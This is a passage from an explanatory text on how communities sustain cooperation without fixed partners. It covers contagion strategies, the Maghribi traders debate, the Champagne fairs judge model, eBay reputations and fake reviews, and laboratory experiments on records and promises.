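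Milgrom and colleagues prove that this rule can be an equilibrium whatever the order in which people meet. With the usual payoffs, it requires a δ of at least two thirds, the same as for penance between two fixed partners. But players need to know both their partner's last move and whether the partner was cheating or punishing, which depends on what the partner's previous partner had done.

### Cooperation without any records

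Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, proved that people in a community who change partners can cooperate even if each knows only what has happened to them personally. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, describes the strategy behind this result as contagion. Each person cooperates until a partner defects, then defects against everyone. A cheat's victim defects against later partners, who do the same to theirs, until eventually the cheat meets only defectors.

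The number of defectors roughly doubles each round at first, so the contagion spreads quickly even in a large group. If people meet at random, about half of a group of 1,000 will be defecting after nine or ten rounds, and half of a group of a million after nineteen or twenty. With the usual payoffs, the threat deters cheating if δ is at least about 0.93 in the smaller group and 0.965 in the larger one, so people in a group a thousand times as large need to be only a little more patient.

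Under this strategy, one mistake can ruin cooperation for everyone. A patient player who has been cheated may also prefer to keep cooperating for a while, to slow the spread of defection. In 1994, Ellison found ways to adjust the strategy so that players would want to follow it and cooperation could recover from rare errors.

People who always defect are a more serious problem. Takuo Sugaya and Wolitzky showed in 2020 that if each player has even a small fixed chance of being a constant defector, cooperation almost disappears in a large enough anonymous group, however patient the other players are. If the chance is 1 per cent, a group of 1,000 will have about ten constant defectors, so the contagion starts in the first round.

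The proof also covers every other strategy. When nobody knows whether ten or eleven players in the group always defect, one more defector barely changes how the others behave, so a selfish player risks little by becoming the eleventh.

Wolitzky concludes that large groups need punishments aimed at particular people, which require a lot of information and communication. Kandori's article also covers such punishments. If people carry labels reflecting their past conduct, partners can tell who is in good standing without knowing the whole history.

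### The Maghribi traders

The best-known historical example of such punishments comes from the Maghribis, Jewish traders from the Muslim lands west of Egypt who worked around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. A merchant in Fustat, now part of Cairo, could avoid a long voyage by sending goods to an agent in Palermo. But the agent could report a lower price than the goods had sold for and keep the difference.

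Greif (1993), in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, argued that the Maghribis solved this problem by forming a coalition. Members hired one another as agents, shared news by letter, and refused to employ anyone who had cheated a member. Greif's evidence came from business letters left in the Cairo Geniza, a synagogue storeroom for discarded writings that might contain the name of God. One modern edition of the traders' papers has 818 documents.

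Greif argues that even a merchant whom the agent never cheated has a reason to join the boycott, because a known cheat has less to lose by cheating again and so costs more to keep honest. Suppose an agent could steal 100 dinars, would lose the job and that year's pay by doing so, and values next year's income at 90 per cent of this year's. Suppose also that one job in four ends each year for reasons unrelated to the agent's conduct.

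An agent with a good name finds another job at once, so pay of 10 dinars a year is steady and worth 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100, which is enough to keep the agent honest. A known cheat whose job ends will not find another. The chance of still having the job next year is only 75 per cent, so the cheat needs 32.5 dinars a year to stay honest. Merchants who care only about their own costs will therefore hire someone else.

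This works only if merchants expect one another to shun cheats. If they expect others to hire a known cheat, he has as much to lose by cheating again as any other agent, so he costs no more to employ. Greif thinks merchants in twelfth-century Genoa expected others to hire cheats, and so relied more on courts and on the value of each separate relationship.

Many Maghribis were both merchants and agents, so an agent who cheated had usually entrusted goods of his own to other agents. In Greif's account of the coalition's rules, members could punish a known cheat by cheating him in turn, without damaging their own reputations.

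### What the letters show

In *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital* (2008), Edwards and Ogilvie rejected this view. They pointed out that Maghribi traders registered partnerships and certified accounts in court, and sued over debts. Muslim authorities sometimes sent soldiers to make a debtor pay. The traders also worked with Muslims, whom the coalition could not threaten with exclusion because they were not members.

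Edwards and Ogilvie also doubted that news travelled well enough for reputation to work. Two brothers in Algeria wrote to a third brother in Jerusalem a year after he died. Traders often disputed what others said about them, and someone who could demand compensation had a reason to invent an accusation.

Delay alone would not necessarily have destroyed the threat. If a trader values next year's profit at 90 per cent of this year's, and the usual payoffs apply once a year, an extra year's delay raises the share of partners who must hear of cheating for the threat to work from 56 to 62 per cent. False accusations are harder to deal with, because they get honest agents punished and make a good name less valuable.

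In *The Maghribi traders*, Greif (2012) answered the critics by going through the traders' letters one by one. The clearest case is Abūn ben Sadaqa of Jerusalem, whom other traders accused of embezzling a Maghribi's money. Abūn complained to a business associate that the associate was ashamed to receive his letters, and wrote elsewhere that nobody in the region would go into business with him. Edwards and Ogilvie had read the letter as evidence of a court case. Greif replied that *majlis*, the word they took to mean a law court, could refer to any place where people gathered.

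In another case, a merchant in Fustat appealed to a court several times against Yaḥyā ben Mūsā, an agent in Tunisia, without success. The merchant then threatened to tell Jewish communities "in east and west" about Yaḥyā's conduct. Yaḥyā reported that people had turned against him and that his debtors were withholding payment. The leader of the North African Jews consoled him by saying that the accuser had a history of false claims. So accusers had reputations too, which offers some protection against invented charges.

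Both Greif and his critics, Edwards and Ogilvie, cite the dealings between Khallūf ben Mūsā and Yeshū‘ā ben Isma‘īl. Khallūf sold Yeshū‘ā's pepper cheaply, later got a better price for his own, and shared the gain with Yeshū‘ā, although the law did not require it. Khallūf was already planning to do less business with Yeshū‘ā, so Greif infers that he was trying to protect his reputation among the other traders. But Khallūf also wrote that he would never have become Yeshū‘ā's partner if he had listened to what people said. Edwards and Ogilvie argue that this shows a bad reputation did not keep a trader out of business.

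To support his reading of the letters, Greif counted at most six court papers about trade disputes among the 745 documents in one collection. Among at least 550 partners and agents of two leading Maghribi merchants, he found no more than ten Muslims. In Genoa between 1155 and 1164, by contrast, outsiders sent or carried at least 18 per cent of the value that went abroad through agents.

The figures on partners are good evidence that the Maghribis preferred to deal with one another. The figures on lawsuits are weaker evidence because, as Greif himself points out, an effective court deters cheating and so hears few cases. An effective boycott by the coalition would also seldom be needed, and the dispute over collective punishment depends on five cases.

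The two sides have moved closer than their language suggests. Greif points out in *Debate Regarding the Magrhibi Traders* that his critics first called the legal system the main means of enforcement but later said that the evidence could not settle its relative importance. In their published article, *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, Edwards and Ogilvie accept that some of the traders formed a web of trusted associates that helped to enforce contracts. Greif accepts that the traders used courts, and adds that a court hearing could make cheating public.

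The letters show merchants reacting to conduct that had not harmed them, but not that all the Maghribis shunned a cheat together. Abūn's case suggests a less coordinated response. The historian Jessica Goldberg concluded that he eventually cleared his name but had little success in keeping or finding associates.

### Evidence from Kampala and Lima

Researchers can observe present-day groups more directly. Wolitzky describes experiments in Kampala, Uganda, in which James Habyarimana and colleagues asked people to divide money with someone else. People were equally generous to their own ethnic group and to others when the recipient couldn't see who they were, but gave more to their own group when the recipient could. They behaved similarly in a prisoner's dilemma in which a third person could punish them. Fear of punishment within the group seems to explain this better than affection for its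 members does.

Friends can also enforce a debt by vouching for the borrower. Suppose A wants to borrow from C, a stranger, and B is a friend of both. If A's friendship with B is worth 100 soles to A, and B's friendship with C is worth 40 soles to B, C can safely lend 40 soles on B's word. For a larger loan, B would rather lose C's friendship than make sure C is repaid.

Dean Karlan and colleagues tested this idea in two shantytowns in Lima, Peru. They estimated the value of each friendship from how much time the two people spent together. As the theory predicts, the weakest friendship in a chain largely determined how useful the chain was for borrowing.

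### A judge who keeps the records

Letters and friends are less useful for spreading reputations in a community so large that most members have no acquaintances in common. Milgrom and colleagues asked how merchants could trade honestly at the Champagne fairs, the centre of European trade in the thirteenth century. Their model starts with traders who never meet the same partner twice and know nothing about a partner's past, so everyone cheats.

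The model then adds a judge who keeps records but has no power to collect money or arrest anyone. Before a deal, each trader can pay the judge to say whether the other has ever failed to pay damages. A trader who is then cheated can pay to bring a complaint, and the judge decides it correctly and awards damages. The cheat can refuse to pay, but the judge records the refusal, and nobody will deal honestly with that person again.

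Traders would normally be tempted to skip the check, since it costs money and mostly protects other people. The judge therefore hears complaints only from traders who checked first, so a partner will cheat anyone who skipped the check.

In one of the paper's examples, an honest deal earns a profit of 1 and cheating earns 7. A check costs ⅓, a complaint costs 3, and half of any payment is lost on the way to the victim. If δ is 0.9, the chance to go on trading is worth (1 − ⅓) × 0.9 / 0.1 = 6. The judge orders damages that cost the cheat 6, and the victim receives 3.

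Every condition is only just met. The damages cancel the 6 extra units the cheat gained, and the victim recovers the cost of complaining. The cheat is barely willing to pay, because the right to keep trading is worth exactly as much as the damages. If damages were higher, the cheat would leave the fairs rather than pay, and victims, expecting no money, would stop complaining.

Nobody cheats in equilibrium, so the traders pay only for the checks and never for complaints or damages. The judge also spares them the work of finding each partner's previous partners and asking what happened.

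The model has fared less well as an account of history. *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?* (Edwards and Ogilvie, 2011) shows that public courts heard merchants' disputes at the fairs. The counts of Champagne ran four levels of courts and appointed fair-wardens, who by the 1260s could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people. Towns and the church ran their own courts, and merchants could often choose between them.

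The rulers also threatened to exclude merchants from the fairs. After some men from Piacenza robbed Italian merchants on their way to Champagne in the 1240s, the count threatened to ban all Piacenzan merchants unless the victims were compensated. This resembles the model's boycott, but a government organised it and aimed it at a whole city. Almendares (2025), in *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, also notes doubts that merchants ever had the private legal code known as the law merchant. In the model, records can still support honest trade without force, even if Champagne is a poor example.

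### What a good name is worth on eBay

eBay keeps a central record much like the judge's, but its customers write the entries. Buyers and sellers may live thousands of miles apart and deal with each other only once, and courts rarely get involved. A buyer who receives a bad product can leave a bad rating, which may drive away the seller's future customers.

In 2006, Paul Resnick and colleagues published a field experiment that measured the value of a good record. An established eBay dealer sold matching batches of old postcards, some under his usual name and some under new names with little history. Buyers were willing to pay about 8 per cent more when he used his usual name. Because he sold similar goods under both kinds of name, better products or service can't easily explain the difference.

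Whether 8 per cent is enough to keep a seller honest depends on how much the seller expects to sell. If δ is 0.99 from one sale to the next, an 8 per cent premium on all later sales is worth about eight times the price of a typical item, so keeping a buyer's money and sending nothing would be a poor bargain. If δ is 0.9, the premium is worth less than three quarters of one item's price, and an expensive sale could easily tempt the seller to cheat.

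This calculation assumes that a seller who cheats loses the whole premium. In a smaller test, Resnick and colleagues gave some of the new sellers one or two bad ratings and found no effect on what buyers would pay. Buyers may already have been wary of newcomers, or may not have read the ratings.

A seller with a bad record can also open another account. Wolitzky explains that this limits how severely a cheat can be punished, because he can never do worse than a newcomer. Eric Friedman and Resnick showed in 2001 that a community can discourage cheats from starting over by making newcomers accept worse terms at first. The lower prices that new sellers received on eBay have much the same effect. Honest newcomers face these worse terms too, because nobody can tell them from returning cheats.

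### Retaliation, inflated ratings and fake reviews

At first, buyers and sellers on eBay rated each other. A cheated buyer gained little by warning others and risked a bad rating in return. Gary Bolton, Ben Greiner and Axel Ockenfels studied ratings from 2006 and 2007 and found strong evidence that sellers retaliated. The two parties' ratings tended to match, and sellers often posted theirs soon after the buyer did, especially when both were negative.

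Until 2008, eBay sellers could answer a bad rating with one of their own. This threat of retaliation shielded dishonest sellers from criticism without protecting honest buyers. Tobias Klein, Christian Lambertz and Konrad Stahl found that after eBay removed this option, buyers became more satisfied and sellers did not leave the site at a higher rate. This suggests that existing sellers started to behave better, though ratings from before and after the change are hard to compare because buyers became freer to criticise.

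In the eBay data that Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis analysed in 2015, the median seller had 100 per cent positive ratings, but many dissatisfied buyers had left no rating. Nosko and Tadelis therefore counted positive ratings as a share of all sales, including unrated ones, and found that this measure better predicted whether a buyer would return to eBay. When dissatisfied buyers stay silent, q in the information condition falls, even if every published rating is honest.

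Sellers can also buy good reviews. Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio studied Amazon sellers who recruited reviewers through Facebook groups. The reviewers bought the product, posted a five-star review and got their money back, so their reviews came from real purchases. Ratings and sales rose during these campaigns. Afterwards, the average rating fell and the share of one-star reviews grew, as would happen if the campaigns had misled customers about quality.

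Governments have since made such reviews riskier to buy. A US Federal Trade Commission rule, in force since October 2024, bans buying and selling fake reviews, including ones written by AI, and allows fines for businesses that knowingly break it. Britain banned fake reviews in April 2025 and requires websites that publish reviews to take reasonable steps against fake ones. These rules add an outside penalty to what is otherwise cheap talk, but the authorities must still identify the fake reviews.

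### Records and promises in the laboratory

Experimenters can avoid false reports by showing players what their partners really did. Bracht and Feltovich did this in the trust game where a one-word message had little effect. The investor saw whether the allocator had split or kept the proceeds the last time an investor trusted them. Seeing this one decision substantially increased cooperation, even though it usually involved a different investor. The effect vanished in the last round, when allocators knew no later investor would see what they did.

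An allocator's record in the trust game is easy to interpret, because the allocator moves second and has no reason to keep the money except profit. In a prisoner's dilemma, a past defection might have been a punishment. Longer histories have had mixed results. Bracht and Feltovich describe two experiments in which investors could see everything an allocator had done. Cooperation rose in one, though by less than when the same pairs stayed together, but not in the other.

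Promises about the future seem to help strangers less. Gabriele Camera, Marco Casari and Maria Bigoni reported in 2013 on a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which players formed new random pairs. Letting them send the group public messages that amounted to binding promises did not increase cooperation.

A binding promise is much stronger than cheap talk, but a promise to cooperate whatever happens gives a selfish partner no reason to cooperate. A record of past conduct lets people cooperate with those who have behaved well and defect against those who have not.

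Outside the laboratory, someone has to make the effort to create the record. Nesterov (2023), in *Experimental investigations on information transmission and cooperation*, tested whether people would. After each round of a prisoner's dilemma with changing partners, players could truthfully report what their partner had done. Groups differed in whether reporting was free or costly, and in whether the report was shown only to the partner's next partner or added to a permanent public record.

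When reporting was free, most players reported, and they cooperated successfully, but few reported when it cost something. Groups in which only the next partner saw a report then failed to build strong cooperation, while groups with a public record still built it because the few reports added up over time.

A permanent record helps so much because reports accumulate. Suppose one victim in ten reports a habitual cheat. If only the next partner sees each report, the chance that a partner has been warned stays at 10 per cent. With a permanent record, it passes 50 per cent after seven victims and reaches 88 per cent after twenty. The first few victims still get little protection, and a cheat who can change names may do so before a warning becomes likely.

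In a second experiment, Nesterov replaced automatically truthful reports with star ratings or written reviews that players could pay to leave. Both led to more cooperation than having no reports, and written reviews worked better than ratings alone. This may be because a reviewer can explain whether a partner who defected was cheating or punishing a cheat, which a one-star rating doesn't show.
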